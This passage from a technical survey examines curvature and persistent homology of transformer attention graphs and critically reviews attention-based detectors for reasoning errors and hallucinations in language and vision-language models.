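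For example, suppose a graph has two groups of four nodes, with every node connected to the rest of its group and a single bridge between the groups. For an edge inside one group that doesn't touch the bridge, each end has three neighbours, two of which they share, so only a third of the weight has to move, by one step. The curvature is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. At the bridge, most neighbours of one end are three steps from most neighbours of the other. The weight has to move an average of at least two steps, so the curvature is 1 − 2, or −1.

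Forman curvature needs no optimisation. For an unweighted graph, *A roadmap for curvature-based geometric data analysis and learning* (2025) gives an edge's curvature as 4 minus the number of edges at one end, minus the number at the other. The bridge, with four edges at each end, scores −4, and the edge inside the group, with three at each end, scores −2. The bridge still scores lower, but the densely connected group now looks negatively curved too, because the formula counts edges and ignores triangles. Topping and colleagues call the definition biased towards negative curvature and propose a "balanced" version that adds terms for triangles and squares.

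Forman curvature is faster to compute than Ollivier curvature. According to Topping and colleagues, the computation time for Ollivier curvature grows with the number of edges times the cube of the largest number of neighbours any node has. For 1,000 tokens, the attention graph of a single head has about half a million edges, and every token neighbours all the others. Both studies of attention graphs use Forman curvature.

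### Why negative curvature suggests a bottleneck

The link between curvature and errors comes from research on graph neural networks, in which each node has a vector and each layer updates it from the node's neighbours. If every node has 10 neighbours, four layers bring in information from up to 10,000 nodes, as a calculation in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* implies. The vector stays the same length, so it can't hold all of this. Alon and Yahav (2020) named this problem over-squashing in *On the Bottleneck of Graph Neural Networks and its Practical Implications*. They found that over-squashing kept popular networks from fitting long-range patterns even in their training data, and that it was less severe in a network that uses attention than in networks that treat all incoming edges equally.

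In the example with two groups, all information passing between the groups must cross the bridge. Topping and colleagues prove a general version of this for undirected graphs. If the balanced curvature of an edge is close enough to its minimum of −2, information from one end of the edge barely reaches many nodes two steps away. They also relate curvature to conductance, which measures the worst bottleneck in the whole graph. *Revisiting Over-smoothing and Over-squashing Using Ollivier-Ricci Curvature* (2022) shows that very negative Ollivier curvature is also associated with local bottlenecks, but notes that the field lacked an adequate measure of over-squashing itself.

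These results don't carry over directly to a language model. In an attention graph every token has an edge to every earlier token, so no earlier token is two steps away, and only the attention weights can create a bottleneck. The direction of the edges is also an obstacle. *Demystifying Topological Message-Passing with Relational Structures* (2025) extends the link between Ollivier curvature and over-squashing to directed graphs, but only when each edge has a matching edge in the opposite direction, which the causal mask rules out.

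Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, analysed over-squashing in transformers without using curvature. They limit how much an input token can affect the last token's final vector by adding up all the paths between them through the layers, each weighted by the attention along it. Early tokens have many such paths, while the last token has only one, from itself to itself in every layer. Suppose two layers both have the attention matrix of the three-token example. Counting attention alone, the last token then draws 0.89 of its final vector from token 1, 0.10 from token 2 and 0.01 from itself. (Real transformers also copy each token's vector past the attention step, which softens the effect.)

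Barbero and colleagues link over-squashing to a simple error. They asked Gemini 1.5 for the last digit of a long string of ones that ended in a zero, and at around 300 digits it began to answer "one". It did much better when the zero came first. This kind of over-squashing depends on a token's position and on attention in all the layers together, so the curvature of an edge in one layer doesn't measure it.

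Even in graph neural networks, the practical importance of negative curvature is in doubt. *Position* (Kormann, Doerr and Lutzeyer, 2026) tested whether accuracy rises with curvature on ten standard datasets, using both Ollivier and balanced Forman curvature. No dataset showed a significant positive relationship for both measures, and one showed a significant negative relationship for both. Methods that add or remove edges to relieve bottlenecks didn't consistently improve accuracy either.

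In *Probing Graph Neural Network Activation Patterns Through Graph Topology*, Tori, Bini and colleagues (2026) studied transformers that take graphs such as molecules as input. The strongest attention weights didn't favour negatively curved edges. But when the researchers reweighted a graph of peptides by the model's attention, the share of negatively curved edges rose from 57% to 84%. Removing the strongly attended edges with negative curvature raised the model's loss by 0.112, compared with 0.015 for those with positive curvature. The researchers interpret the model's reliance on negatively curved edges as a defect, but it also means negative curvature can mark connections that a working model needs.

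### Directed Forman curvature on three tokens

Kim, Lutzeyer and Guo (2026), in *Attention-Graph Curvature for the Verification of Mathematical Reasoning*, use a directed form of Forman curvature from Sreejith, Jost and colleagues (2016), *Forman curvature for directed networks*. They average the attention matrices of a layer's heads and remove self-attention. Each edge runs from the token that attends to the token it attends to, and an edge with attention *a* gets the weight *w* = −ln *a*. Strong attention therefore means a small *w*. The curvature of an edge *e* is

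$$F(e) = 2 - \sqrt{w_e}\left(\sum_{e' \text{ into the source}} \frac{1}{\sqrt{w_{e'}}} + \sum_{e' \text{ out of the target}} \frac{1}{\sqrt{w_{e'}}}\right).$$

The three-token example has three edges:

| Edge | Attention | *w* | Neighbouring edges that count | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2→1 | 0.6 | 0.51 | 3→2 | 1.44 |
| 3→1 | 0.7 | 0.36 | none | 2 |
| 3→2 | 0.2 | 1.61 | 2→1 | 0.22 |

For the edge 3→2, nothing enters token 3, and the only edge that leaves token 2 is 2→1. The curvature is 2 − √(1.61/0.51), or about 0.22. This edge has the lowest value because it is a weak connection next to a strong one, a pattern Kim and colleagues call a local bottleneck. The edge 3→1 has no neighbours that count, so it gets the maximum of 2, as does the edge from the last token to the first in any text.

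An edge's curvature depends on how many neighbours it has as well as on their weights. If an edge and its *k* neighbours all have the same weight, its curvature is 2 − *k*, which is −1 for three neighbours and −298 for 300. Kim and colleagues therefore warn that a negative value doesn't establish a bottleneck or an error. Outside attention graphs, Sreejith and colleagues found negative values on most edges of the real directed networks they studied, such as flights between airports, and He and colleagues found mostly negative Ricci curvature among the token embeddings of several language models.

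### Finding the first wrong step

Kim and colleagues tested whether curvature helps find errors in mathematical solutions. They used *ProcessBench* (2024), a benchmark in which a detector must identify the first wrong step of a solution or conclude that all steps are correct. Human experts labelled the steps. Errors can be miscalculations, invalid deductions, misunderstood concepts or missing conditions. The benchmark has 3,400 solutions, mostly to competition-level problems, according to *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation* (2025).

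The score is the harmonic mean of a detector's accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on faulty ones. Flagging a faulty solution at the wrong step counts as a miss. A detector that marks 60% of the correct solutions as error-free and finds the exact first error in 30% of the faulty ones scores 0.40.

The test covered 1,994 solutions by seven open models with at most 8 billion parameters. The researchers ran each model on its own solutions, so the attention weights came from the model that had made the errors, unlike in Noël's test on formal proofs. The solutions fall into 22 combinations of model and problem set. For each combination, the researchers trained four existing kinds of detector with and without curvature features. These features were the minimum, maximum and three quartiles of the edge curvatures in each layer.

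As a control, they also added two simpler sets of attention features to the same detectors. One set contains the same five quantiles of the weights *w*, without the curvature formula. The other contains the entropy and concentration of each attention row and the share that goes to the first token. These are the average scores:

| Detector | Alone | With quantiles of *w* | With row statistics | With curvature | *p*, curvature against alone |
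|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noël's five statistics, logistic regression | 0.326 | 0.317 | 0.330 | 0.347 | below 0.001 |
| Step's last hidden state, logistic regression | 0.183 | 0.187 | 0.185 | 0.191 | 0.044 |
| Step's last hidden state, small neural network | 0.299 | 0.303 | 0.302 | 0.304 | 0.483 |
| ReProbe, a small transformer that reads every token of the step | 0.293 | 0.307 | 0.310 | 0.347 | 0.0011 |

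Curvature raised the average score of all four detectors, by between 0.005 and 0.054. The *p*-values compare curvature only with the original detector. If we correct them for testing four detectors, only the results for ReProbe and Noël's statistics remain significant. The 22 combinations share many problems, so they are not fully independent.

Kim and colleagues didn't test whether curvature beats the two simpler sets of attention features. Curvature's lead over the better set is 0.037 for ReProbe and 0.018 for Noël's statistics, but less than 0.004 for the detectors that use only the last hidden state. On GSM8K's school-level problems, both simpler sets helped Noël's statistics more than curvature did. For ReProbe, curvature was ahead on all four sets of problems.

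Kim and colleagues suggest that ReProbe gained most because it receives the curvature at every token of a step and can use how it varies. A less interesting possibility is that ReProbe may benefit from information about the step's length and its position in the solution, which its curvature values also reflect because curvature falls as neighbours accumulate. Earlier tokens have one incoming edge for each token that follows them in the step. The last token has no incoming edges yet, so half of the formula is empty for the two detectors that use only that token. The simpler features carry less information about length and position, since neither adds up neighbouring edges and the entropy is adjusted for the number of tokens. A control that supplied position and step length directly would show whether this matters.

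ReProbe also scored low without curvature. With curvature it scored 0.347, the same as plain logistic regression on Noël's statistics with curvature. Results varied widely across combinations of model and dataset. ReProbe rose from 0.100 to 0.327 on the MATH solutions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, but fell from 0.372 to 0.232 on the GSM8K solutions of Qwen2-1.5B, where only four of the 41 solutions were correct.

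All of these scores are low in absolute terms, partly because each detector was trained on fewer than 100 solutions. The usual tool for this task is a process reward model, a language model trained to grade reasoning steps. One of the models in *Uncertainty-Based Methods* was trained on 264,000 examples. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) introduces a new way to train such models, but the best overall result it reports on ProcessBench still comes from a model trained on labelled steps at large scale. Kim and colleagues didn't test whether curvature would improve a process reward model.

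Curvature at least takes little time to compute. A forward pass took 118 milliseconds on average. Returning and averaging the attention matrices added 14.6 milliseconds and computing the curvature features added 6.8, which together increased the time by 18%. Memory is a tighter limit, because in 12 of the 22 combinations the attention matrices for the longest texts didn't fit on a 24-gigabyte graphics card.

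### Curvature in hallucinated answers

In *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs*, Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues looked for bottlenecks in answers to factual questions from TruthfulQA and NQ-Open. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B. GPT-4 labelled the answers. On 100 prompts that the researchers checked by hand, its labels were right for 87% to 92% of the answers, depending on the model.

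The researchers computed the mean Forman curvature of each head in the last five layers for answers to NQ-Open questions. In Llama and Mistral, hallucinated answers had lower curvature than correct ones in most heads. In Phi-4 and Qwen3, this was true of most heads only in the last layer. They conclude that information flows less freely when a model hallucinates.

Their formula uses the attention weights themselves where Kim and colleagues use −ln *a*, and this changes what low curvature means. In the three-token example, this change alone lowers the curvature of edge 2→1 from 1.44 to 0.27 and raises that of edge 3→2 from 0.22 to 1.42, which reverses their order. With raw weights, an edge has low curvature when it is strong and its neighbours are weak, which fits the idea that too much information depends on a single connection. With logarithms, low curvature instead marks a weak edge with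 strong neighbours. Both studies associate low curvature with bottlenecks, but because they measure nearly opposite patterns, neither result supports the other.

Raw weights also make the sums unstable. An edge with a weight of one millionth contributes a thousand times as much as an edge with a weight of 1, and most attention rows contain many tiny weights. Kim and colleagues chose logarithms for this reason.

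Answer length could also explain the difference in curvature between hallucinated and correct answers, because each additional token adds neighbours and lowers the curvature. Jalilifard and colleagues leave features built from edge curvatures out of their detector partly because those features would depend on length. But they report no check for length when they compare the curvature of hallucinated and correct answers.

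### A detector without curvature

Jalilifard and colleagues' detector is a linear probe on two other quantities. The first is "outgoingness", the total attention that the two tokens of an edge give to other tokens, which the probe takes at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles in each head. The second is the joint entropy of each head's attention matrix. They present both as simplified relatives of curvature, and say they also replaced the full formula because it requires too much computation. A program can avoid that computation by calculating the sum over each token's edges once and reusing it for every edge that needs it.

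Outgoingness measures self-attention. Each row of the attention matrix sums to 1, so the attention a token gives to others is 1 minus the attention it gives itself. For the edge 3→2 in the example, outgoingness is (1 − 0.1) + (1 − 0.4) = 1.5. It doesn't depend on which other tokens receive the attention, so it can't detect a bottleneck between them. Like the attention score of Sriramanan and colleagues, it uses only the diagonal of the matrix.

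The table gives AUROC averaged over the two datasets and two sampling temperatures. EigenScore is the score that INSIDE computes.

| Model | LapEigvals | EigenScore | Outgoingness and entropy | 10th percentile of outgoingness only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.777 | 0.767 | 0.815 | 0.797 |
| Phi-4 | 0.792 | 0.818 | 0.831 | 0.810 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.764 | 0.790 | 0.788 | 0.766 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.768 | 0.717 | 0.784 | 0.754 |

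A single percentile per head, computed from self-attention alone, did about as well as LapEigvals. Adding the other percentiles and the entropy raised the average by about 0.02.

Jalilifard and colleagues report an average AUC gain of about 0.034 over the baselines. This figure matches the results for a larger feature set that also includes each head's mean self-attention, and it averages the gains over both baselines. Against the better baseline in each of the 16 tests, the features in the table gained about 0.013 on average and did worse in three, so the paper's claim that the probe "consistently outperformed" the baselines is too strong. Adding mean self-attention raised AUC by less than 0.005, as expected if outgoingness already contains most of that information.

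Hallucinated answers had more self-attention in most heads of Phi-4 and Qwen3, but less in most heads of Llama and Mistral, where attention was also more diffuse. Jalilifard and colleagues describe both patterns as "impaired context sharing", because a token can take too little from the context or draw on it too diffusely. This explanation is hard to test because a change in either direction would confirm it. They also acknowledge that their features can't distinguish impaired sharing from attention sinks or a lack of knowledge.

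### Diffuse attention and the curvature penalty

Jalilifard and colleagues connect entropy to curvature through the subtracted part of Forman's formula, which they call the penalty. They argue that the penalty is smallest when attention is uniform. Entropy is largest then, so they use entropy as a substitute that takes less computation. By this reasoning, more diffuse attention should mean a smaller penalty and higher curvature. But Llama's hallucinated answers had more diffuse attention and lower curvature.

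A small calculation shows how both can happen. For an edge that carries a share *p_v* of a token's attention, the token's other edges contribute a penalty equal to the sum of √(*p_v*/*p_z*) over their shares *p_z*. The table averages this over all of the token's edges:

| How the token divides its attention | Entropy | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.64 | 2.8 |
| Evenly over three tokens | 1.10 | 2 |
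| Evenly over six tokens | 1.79 | 5 |
| 0.5, 0.499, 0.001 | 0.70 | 15.6 |

With three tokens, uniform attention gives the smallest penalty, as the argument requires. But doubling the number of tokens raises both the entropy and the penalty. If hallucinated answers are longer, they will tend to have higher entropy and lower curvature even if the model attends in the same way. The relationship can also fail at a fixed length, as in the last row, where one tiny weight makes the penalty very large but hardly affects the entropy. A row can therefore be more diffuse than the first and still have a much larger penalty.

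Length therefore also affects the probe, although Jalilifard and colleagues describe their features as independent of response length. Joint entropy depends on length. When each row's weights sum to 1, the joint entropy of a matrix with *T* tokens equals ln *T* plus the average entropy of its rows, and both terms tend to grow with the text. Leaving out self-attention changes the weights slightly but doesn't remove this dependence. The study reports no comparison of answers of equal length, which would show how much of the curvature difference and of the probe's accuracy remains.

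## Coherence between prompt, answer, layers and image regions

The curvature of an edge depends only on the weights next to it, while other measures describe whether larger parts of the attention pattern are connected. Some measure how strongly an answer is connected to its prompt, others how long connections last from layer to layer, or whether attention to an image forms a single region. The measures for text use persistent homology, a method from topology that records how the pieces of a network connect.

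### Merging tokens in order of attention

Persistent homology starts with every token as a separate piece and adds connections one at a time, strongest attention first. Each time a connection joins two pieces, the procedure records the distance at which they merged. Distance here is 1 minus the attention weight. In the three-token example, tokens 1 and 3 are 0.3 apart, tokens 1 and 2 are 0.4 apart, and tokens 2 and 3 are 0.8 apart. Tokens 1 and 3 therefore merge at 0.3, and token 2 joins them at 0.4. The last connection, between tokens 2 and 3, closes a loop because both tokens are already in the same piece. Persistent homology can record loops as well.

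The list of merge distances covers every cut-off at once, so we don't have to choose one, as we would with an ordinary network. In the example, keeping only weights above 0.65 would leave one connection, while a cut-off of 0.55 would leave two. The same procedure is a standard way to find the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of connections that links every node. The example's tree has a length of 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7.

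### Attaching the answer to the prompt

Bazarova and colleagues posted their detector, TOHA, in 2025 and published it at the ACL conference in 2026. It measures how far the tokens of an answer are from the prompt, which here includes the retrieved documents. TOHA sets all distances between prompt tokens to 0, so the prompt is one piece from the start, and then adds up the distances at which the answer tokens join it. The researchers call this sum a topological divergence, and they prove that it equals the length of the minimal spanning forest that attaches the answer to the prompt. Dividing by the number of answer tokens |*R*| gives one score per head:

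$$d = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{(i,j)\in F}(1-a_{ij}),$$

where *F* is the set of connections in the forest. The score runs from 0 to 1. If tokens 1 and 2 of the example are the prompt and token 3 is the answer, the answer attaches through its weight of 0.7 on token 1, at a distance of 0.3. Had its strongest link to the prompt been 0.3, the distance would be 0.7.

An answer token can attach to the prompt through other answer tokens. Suppose the first token of a ten-token answer places a weight of 0.5 on a prompt token, and each of the other nine places 0.9 on the answer token before it. The distances add up to 0.5 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.4, which divided by ten tokens gives a score of 0.14, even though nine of the tokens place at most 0.1 of their attention on the prompt. A head that mostly attends to the previous token will therefore give almost any answer a low score.

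The topology also matters less than the name suggests. If every answer token places more than half its attention on a single earlier token, the forest consists of those connections, and the score is 1 minus the average of the largest weights in each row, which can be found without building the forest. The forest can give a different score when attention is more evenly divided, because it ignores direction and can attach an answer token to the prompt through a later token that attends to both.

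### Choosing the heads

Most heads don't separate supported answers from hallucinated ones, so TOHA uses a small labelled set to find those that do. It ranks the heads by how much higher their average score is for hallucinated answers than for supported ones. It then tries averaging the scores of the top one to ten heads and keeps the number that gives the best AUROC on the labelled set. A new answer's score is the average over the chosen heads, and a high score signals hallucination.

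Bazarova and colleagues used 100 labelled answers in their main tests and found that 50 worked nearly as well. A single attention head was often enough for strong results. The same four heads in Mistral-7B and the same three in Llama-2-7B separated the classes well on several datasets.

### How well TOHA detects unsupported answers

The tests covered five models and five datasets. MS MARCO (long answers to questions) and CNN/DM (news summaries) come from RAGTruth and were already annotated. For CoQA, SQuAD and XSum (one-sentence summaries), the researchers generated the answers and used GPT-4o in the labelling. The table compares TOHA's AUROC with that of two alternatives. SelfCheckGPT samples 20 more answers and checks whether they agree with the original, while the entropy score uses the model's output probabilities.

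| Dataset | Mistral-7B: TOHA | SelfCheckGPT | Entropy | Llama-2-13B: TOHA | SelfCheckGPT | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| CNN/DM | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| CoQA | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| SQuAD | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| XSum | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

Across 21 combinations of model and dataset, TOHA did better than SelfCheckGPT in 13, tied in one and did worse in seven. In a timing test on 16 examples, TOHA took about a seventh as long as SelfCheckGPT, even when SelfCheckGPT generated only one extra answer.

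TOHA's AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.96 across the five models on CoQA and SQuAD, but from 0.56 to 0.76 on the other three datasets. Bazarova and colleagues attribute the lower scores to long answers, in which hallucinated tokens are only a small part of the text. The labeling may also have made CoQA and SQuAD easier. On those datasets, an answer counted as supported if it matched a reference answer exactly, and as hallucinated if it had little overlap with any reference answer and GPT-4o confirmed the error. Answers between these extremes, such as correct paraphrases, seem to have received no label. If so, TOHA only had to distinguish exact matches, which are often phrases copied from the passage, from answers that look quite different. A deployed detector would face a harder task because it would also have to judge the answers in between.

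The researchers also chose heads on one dataset and tested them on another, using Mistral-7B. On XSum and CNN/DM, the scores stayed within the usual variation between runs. But Mistral's scores on these two datasets were already low, so they could not fall much further, and a comparison based on five runs can miss moderate drops. On the other datasets, the transferred heads remained competitive with the other methods.

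Two controls support the use of the divergence. When the researchers kept the distances inside the prompt instead of setting them to 0, AUROC on CoQA fell from about 0.90 to 0.75 for one model and 0.60 for another. They also selected heads in the same way but replaced the divergence with a feature from an earlier detector, the ratio of attention on the context to attention on the answer. This gave an AUROC of 0.76 on CoQA with Llama-2-7B, compared with 0.90 for TOHA. They didn't test the average largest weight, a comparison that would show whether the spanning forest adds anything.

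### Copying heads and the first token

The heads that TOHA selects are often among the model's 25 strongest copying heads. A copying head attends to what followed an earlier occurrence of the current pattern, which lets the model repeat a phrase from the prompt. This explains why the selected heads respond to unsupported answers, since there is nothing in the prompt to copy. It also allows a version of TOHA that needs no labelled answers and instead averages the divergence over a model's top four copying heads. With Llama-2-7B, this version had an AUROC of 0.89 on CoQA and 0.62 on MS MARCO, close to the labelled version's 0.90 and 0.65. With Mistral-7B, the AUROC fell further, from 0.89 to 0.77 on CoQA and from 0.76 to 0.66 on MS MARCO.

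When a copying head finds no match, it tends to attend to the first token. Bazarova and colleagues observed this pattern more often in hallucinated answers. This should make their score, TOHA, less effective, because the first token is part of the prompt. An answer token with a weight of 0.9 on the first token is at a distance of only 0.1, so it appears strongly connected to the prompt, like the answer attached to a sink in the three-token example. TOHA can still work if supported answers have even stronger links to the words they copy, and its results suggest that they usually do in the selected heads. Excluding the first token from the prompt might separate hallucinated and supported answers better, but the study didn't test this.

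### Support and truth

TOHA measures whether the supplied context supports an answer, not whether the answer is true. An answer that copies a wrong date from a document tends to get a low hallucination score, while one that corrects the date tends to get a high score because nothing in the prompt matches it. This target was deliberate, and the instructions for SQuAD told the models to answer strictly from the given context.

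Computer code is a useful test of whether the divergence can detect more than failed copying, because a correct program is usually not a passage from its prompt. Voronkova, Trofimov and colleagues (2026), in *CodeTD*, a study by some of the same researchers, counted a program as hallucinated if it failed the functional tests for its problem. They computed the divergence in both directions, along with a version that tracks loops, and added average self-attention. A trained classifier, gradient-boosted decision trees, combined these features from every head. These are the AUROCs for programs by DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B:

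| Method | HumanEval | MBPP | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of prompt | 0.580 | 0.495 | 0.549 |
| Length of program | 0.585 | 0.554 | 0.547 |
| Probe on log-determinants | 0.788 | 0.773 | 0.675 |
| LapEigvals | 0.817 | 0.776 | 0.646 |
| CodeTD | 0.864 | 0.812 | 0.692 |

Voronkova and colleagues used different problems for training and testing, and length alone predicted little. A detector could still do well by recognising which problems are hard, so they also had the classifier choose among several solutions to the same problem. For every model, the chosen solutions passed the tests more often than randomly selected ones. This suggests that the features carry information about the solution as well as the problem. It is less clear how much of this information comes from topology, because the classifier also uses self-attention, which predicts errors on its own.

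The study describes a high divergence, and later a low one, as a sign that the program is detached from the prompt. The formula supports the first reading. The classifier learns the polarity of each feature from the data, so the inconsistency doesn't affect the scores, but the results don't confirm that incorrect programs are generally more detached.

### Following loops through the layers

TOHA treats each head separately, while *HalluZig* (EACL 2026) follows the attention graph from one layer to the next. The paper suggests that factual answers rely on connections that remain stable through the layers, and that hallucinations produce many short-lived ones.

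Ordinary persistent homology works on sequences of graphs in which connections are only added, but between layers connections also disappear. Zigzag persistence handles both. HalluZig averages the heads of each layer and keeps the strongest 10% of the connections. Between each pair of neighbouring layers, it inserts a graph that contains the connections of both. Going from a layer to this combined graph only adds connections, and going from there to the next layer only removes them, so zigzag persistence can track each loop from its first appearance to its last.

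Suppose one layer of a three-token text connects token 1 to tokens 2 and 3, and the second layer connects token 2 to tokens 1 and 3. Neither layer has a loop, but the combined graph has all three connections and therefore one loop, which disappears in the second layer. A loop lasts through several layers only if every connection in it stays among the strongest 10% in all of them. Long-lived loops therefore measure how stable the strongest connections are. They don't show that a model is reasoning in circles, although the paper offers this as one interpretation.

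The number of loops in a single layer depends almost entirely on the text's length and very little on its content. In any graph, the number of independent loops equals the number of connections minus the number of nodes plus the number of separate pieces. If a tenth of the token pairs are connected, a 100-token text has 495 connections among its 4,950 pairs, so a layer whose graph is in one piece always has 396 loops. With 200 tokens, it has 1,791. Only the loops' lifetimes can show how attention changes between layers.

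To obtain features for a classifier, the researchers plot each loop as a point, with the layer where it appears on one axis and the layer where it disappears on the other. They summarise the plot in one of three ways. A persistence image blurs the points into a 32-by-32 heat map, persistence entropy measures how evenly the loops' lifetimes are distributed, and a Betti curve counts the loops at each stage. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, makes the prediction.

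Persistence images worked best in most tests. The main results are from the best of several runs, and an appendix gives the average of five. The table compares both sets of results with the strongest attention-based baseline in the same study.

| Dataset and model | Best run | Average | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAVA, Llama-2-7B | 0.821 | 0.787 | 0.723 (attention score) |
| FAVA, Llama-3-8B | 0.826 | 0.789 | 0.682 (attention score) |
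| NQ-Open, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.730 | 0.683 | 0.748 (LapEigvals) |
| NQ-Open, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.712 | 0.673 | 0.694 (eigenvalues of *A*) |
| TruthfulQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.733 | 0.659 | 0.589 (LapEigvals) |
| TruthfulQA, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.641 | 0.621 | 0.581 (attention score) |

On FAVA, a set of passages with errors marked by people, HalluZig's trained classifier is compared with the untrained score of Sriramanan and colleagues. Binkowski and colleagues found that training alone can make a large difference, even when the quantity used is the same. On NQ-Open the baselines also include trained probes, and HalluZig's average is below the best of them for both models. HalluZig is ahead on TruthfulQA, but LapEigvals reached only 0.589 there, compared with the 0.829 its developers reported. The HalluZig researchers attribute this difference mainly to their much more unbalanced labels, though they also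 used a different sampling temperature.

In a separate test, tracking loops across layers gave an F1 score almost 13 points higher than applying ordinary persistent homology to each layer alone. This supports the idea that changes between layers matter. The more specific claim about short-lived loops remains untested, because the detector treats loops that last fewer than five layers as noise and discards them.

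A classifier trained on one model and applied to another beat the untrained attention score by 3 points on Llama-3-8B and 7 points on Vicuna-7B.

Using features from only the first 70% of the layers, *HalluZig* kept more than 98% of its final F1 score on FAVA. The researchers take this as a sign that hallucinations form before the last layers. However, the reported detection rates imply that about 56 of the 92 test passages contained errors, so flagging every passage would give an F1 of about 0.76, which is 94% of the full detector's average of about 0.81. AUROC at each depth would better test whether the detector can tell the passages apart.

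### Attention across an image

Models that accept images cut them into patches and turn each patch into a token. Too little attention to these tokens doesn't always explain why a model describes an object that isn't there. *When Looking Is Not Enough* gives an example from LLaVA-1.5, an open vision–language model. Asked whether a cricket bat was under the batter's body, the model wrongly answered yes, and its total attention to the image was highest in the layer that produced that answer.

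The researchers therefore measure how attention is arranged on the image. They place the newest token's attention weights back on the grid of patches. For each patch, they add the weights of its four neighbours and subtract four times its own weight, which gives 0 wherever attention is even. A head's Laplacian energy is the square root of the sum of the squared results, and a layer's energy is the average over its heads. Unlike Dirichlet energy, this measure compares the attention weights themselves and uses the image grid to define neighbours.

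The argument that fragmented attention has high energy depends on boundary length. If attention is spread evenly over one region, the result is 0 inside the region and 0 far outside it, so only patches along the boundary contribute. Splitting the region into *K* compact pieces of the same total area multiplies the boundary length by about √*K*, and the squared energy rises roughly in proportion to that length. For example, a square of 4 by 4 patches has a boundary of 16 patch sides, while four separate squares of 2 by 2 have 32 in total.

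This comparison assumes that the total area stays the same. When it changes, energy also depends on how concentrated attention is. In these examples, a total weight of 1 is divided evenly among patches away from the edge of the image:

| Where the attention goes | Laplacian energy |
|---|---|
| One patch | 4.47 |
| Four separate patches | 2.24 |
| One block of 2 by 2 patches | 1.22 |
| Sixteen separate patches | 1.12 |
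| One block of 4 by 4 patches | 0.40 |

Attention to scattered patches has more energy than attention to a compact block of the same size, as the argument predicts. But attention to a single patch has the most energy, and sixteen scattered patches have less than a compact block of four. Attention correctly focused on a small object can therefore have more energy than scattered attention. The measure used in practice also grows with the total attention to the image, which the mathematical argument holds constant.

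The paper includes a theorem that hallucination raises the expected squared energy. The theorem assumes that hallucinated attention is a smooth pattern plus random variation between patches, and such variation raises the energy by definition. It does not show that real hallucinations have this form.

### Using the energy to correct answers

The study uses the energy to choose layers within a single computation, not to classify answers as right or wrong, so it has no AUROC to compare with the text-based detectors. A layer's answer is the one the model would give if that layer were the last. On questions from the MME benchmark that the model got wrong, the layer with the most attention to the image had the right answer in 7.7% of cases, compared with 43% for the layer with the lowest energy.

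They conclude that the low-energy layer often gives the correct answer. But MME consists of yes-or-no questions, so a layer with random answers would be right half the time. The 43% could come from layers where the answer isn't fixed yet, while the layer with the most attention usually already has the final, wrong one.

Their correction method, LaSCD, finds the layer with the highest energy and moves the output away from that layer's prediction. If *z* stands for the scores of the possible next tokens, the basic version is

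$$z_{\text{new}} = 1.1\,z_{\text{final}} - 0.1\,z_{\text{peak}}.$$

A token that scored 8 in the final layer and 10 in the peak layer drops to 7.8, and one that scored 8 in the final layer and 4 in the peak layer rises to 8.4. For some tasks, the method also adds a small share of the scores from the lowest-energy layer. The method needs no training and no second run of the model.

LaSCD raised LLaVA-1.5's average accuracy on POPE, which asks whether particular objects are in an image, from 79.8% to 87.2%, slightly above the 86.8% of the best earlier method. It also lowered the share of the model's detailed captions that mentioned an absent object from 50.0% to 40.6%, without lowering the share of real objects that the captions mentioned.

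To test whether the energy is responsible, the researchers chose the layers in other ways. The error score in this table is the average of the percentage of captions that mention an object absent from the image and the percentage of all mentioned objects that are absent from it.

| How the method chooses layers | Error score |
|---|---|
| No correction | 32.7 |
| Total attention to the image | 30.4 |
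| Always layer 20 | 29.0 |
| Entropy of attention | 28.8 |
| Laplacian energy in one dimension | 26.4 |
| Laplacian energy on the image grid | 26.2 |

Always using layer 20 achieved more than half of the improvement, so much of the benefit comes from contrasting the output with any earlier layer. Choosing the layer by energy improved the results further. The one-dimensional version did almost as well as the full one, although it compares each patch only with the previous and next patches in reading order and ignores those above and below. Sharp changes in attention seem useful for choosing a layer, but the shape of the attended region, on which the boundary argument depends, adds very little.

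## Metrics and learned manifolds for what attention produces

Two heads with identical attention weights can output very different vectors, because their outputs also depend on the tokens' value vectors. Some researchers therefore study the geometry of the outputs instead of the weights. They often describe the outputs as points on a manifold, a space that looks flat in any small region but may curve overall, like the surface of a sphere.

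### Distance as a change in the model's output

A pullback metric treats two inputs as far apart if the model's output changes a lot between them. Cavanagh, Hirst and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Geometry*, computed such a metric for whole prompts. A prompt enters the model as a list of vectors, one per token. A small change *δ* to these vectors changes the score of each possible next token *v* by an amount *dℓ_v*. The squared length of the change is

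$$\lVert\delta\rVert^2 = \sum_v p_v\,(d\ell_v - \overline{d\ell})^2,$$

where *p_v* is the probability of token *v* and the bar marks the average under these probabilities. This is the Fisher information metric applied to the model's next-token distribution.

For example, suppose only two next tokens are possible and an edit raises the score of one of them by 0.2. If both have a probability of 0.5, the squared length is 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.01, so the length is 0.1. If the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, the same edit has a length of only 0.02, because it barely changes the model's prediction.

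Cavanagh and colleagues point out that this isn't strictly a Riemannian metric, because some changes have zero length. A nine-token message in Qwen3-0.6B consists of 9,216 numbers, but the model's prediction depends on a final vector of only 1,024. To a first approximation, at least 8,192 independent directions of change therefore have no effect on the output.

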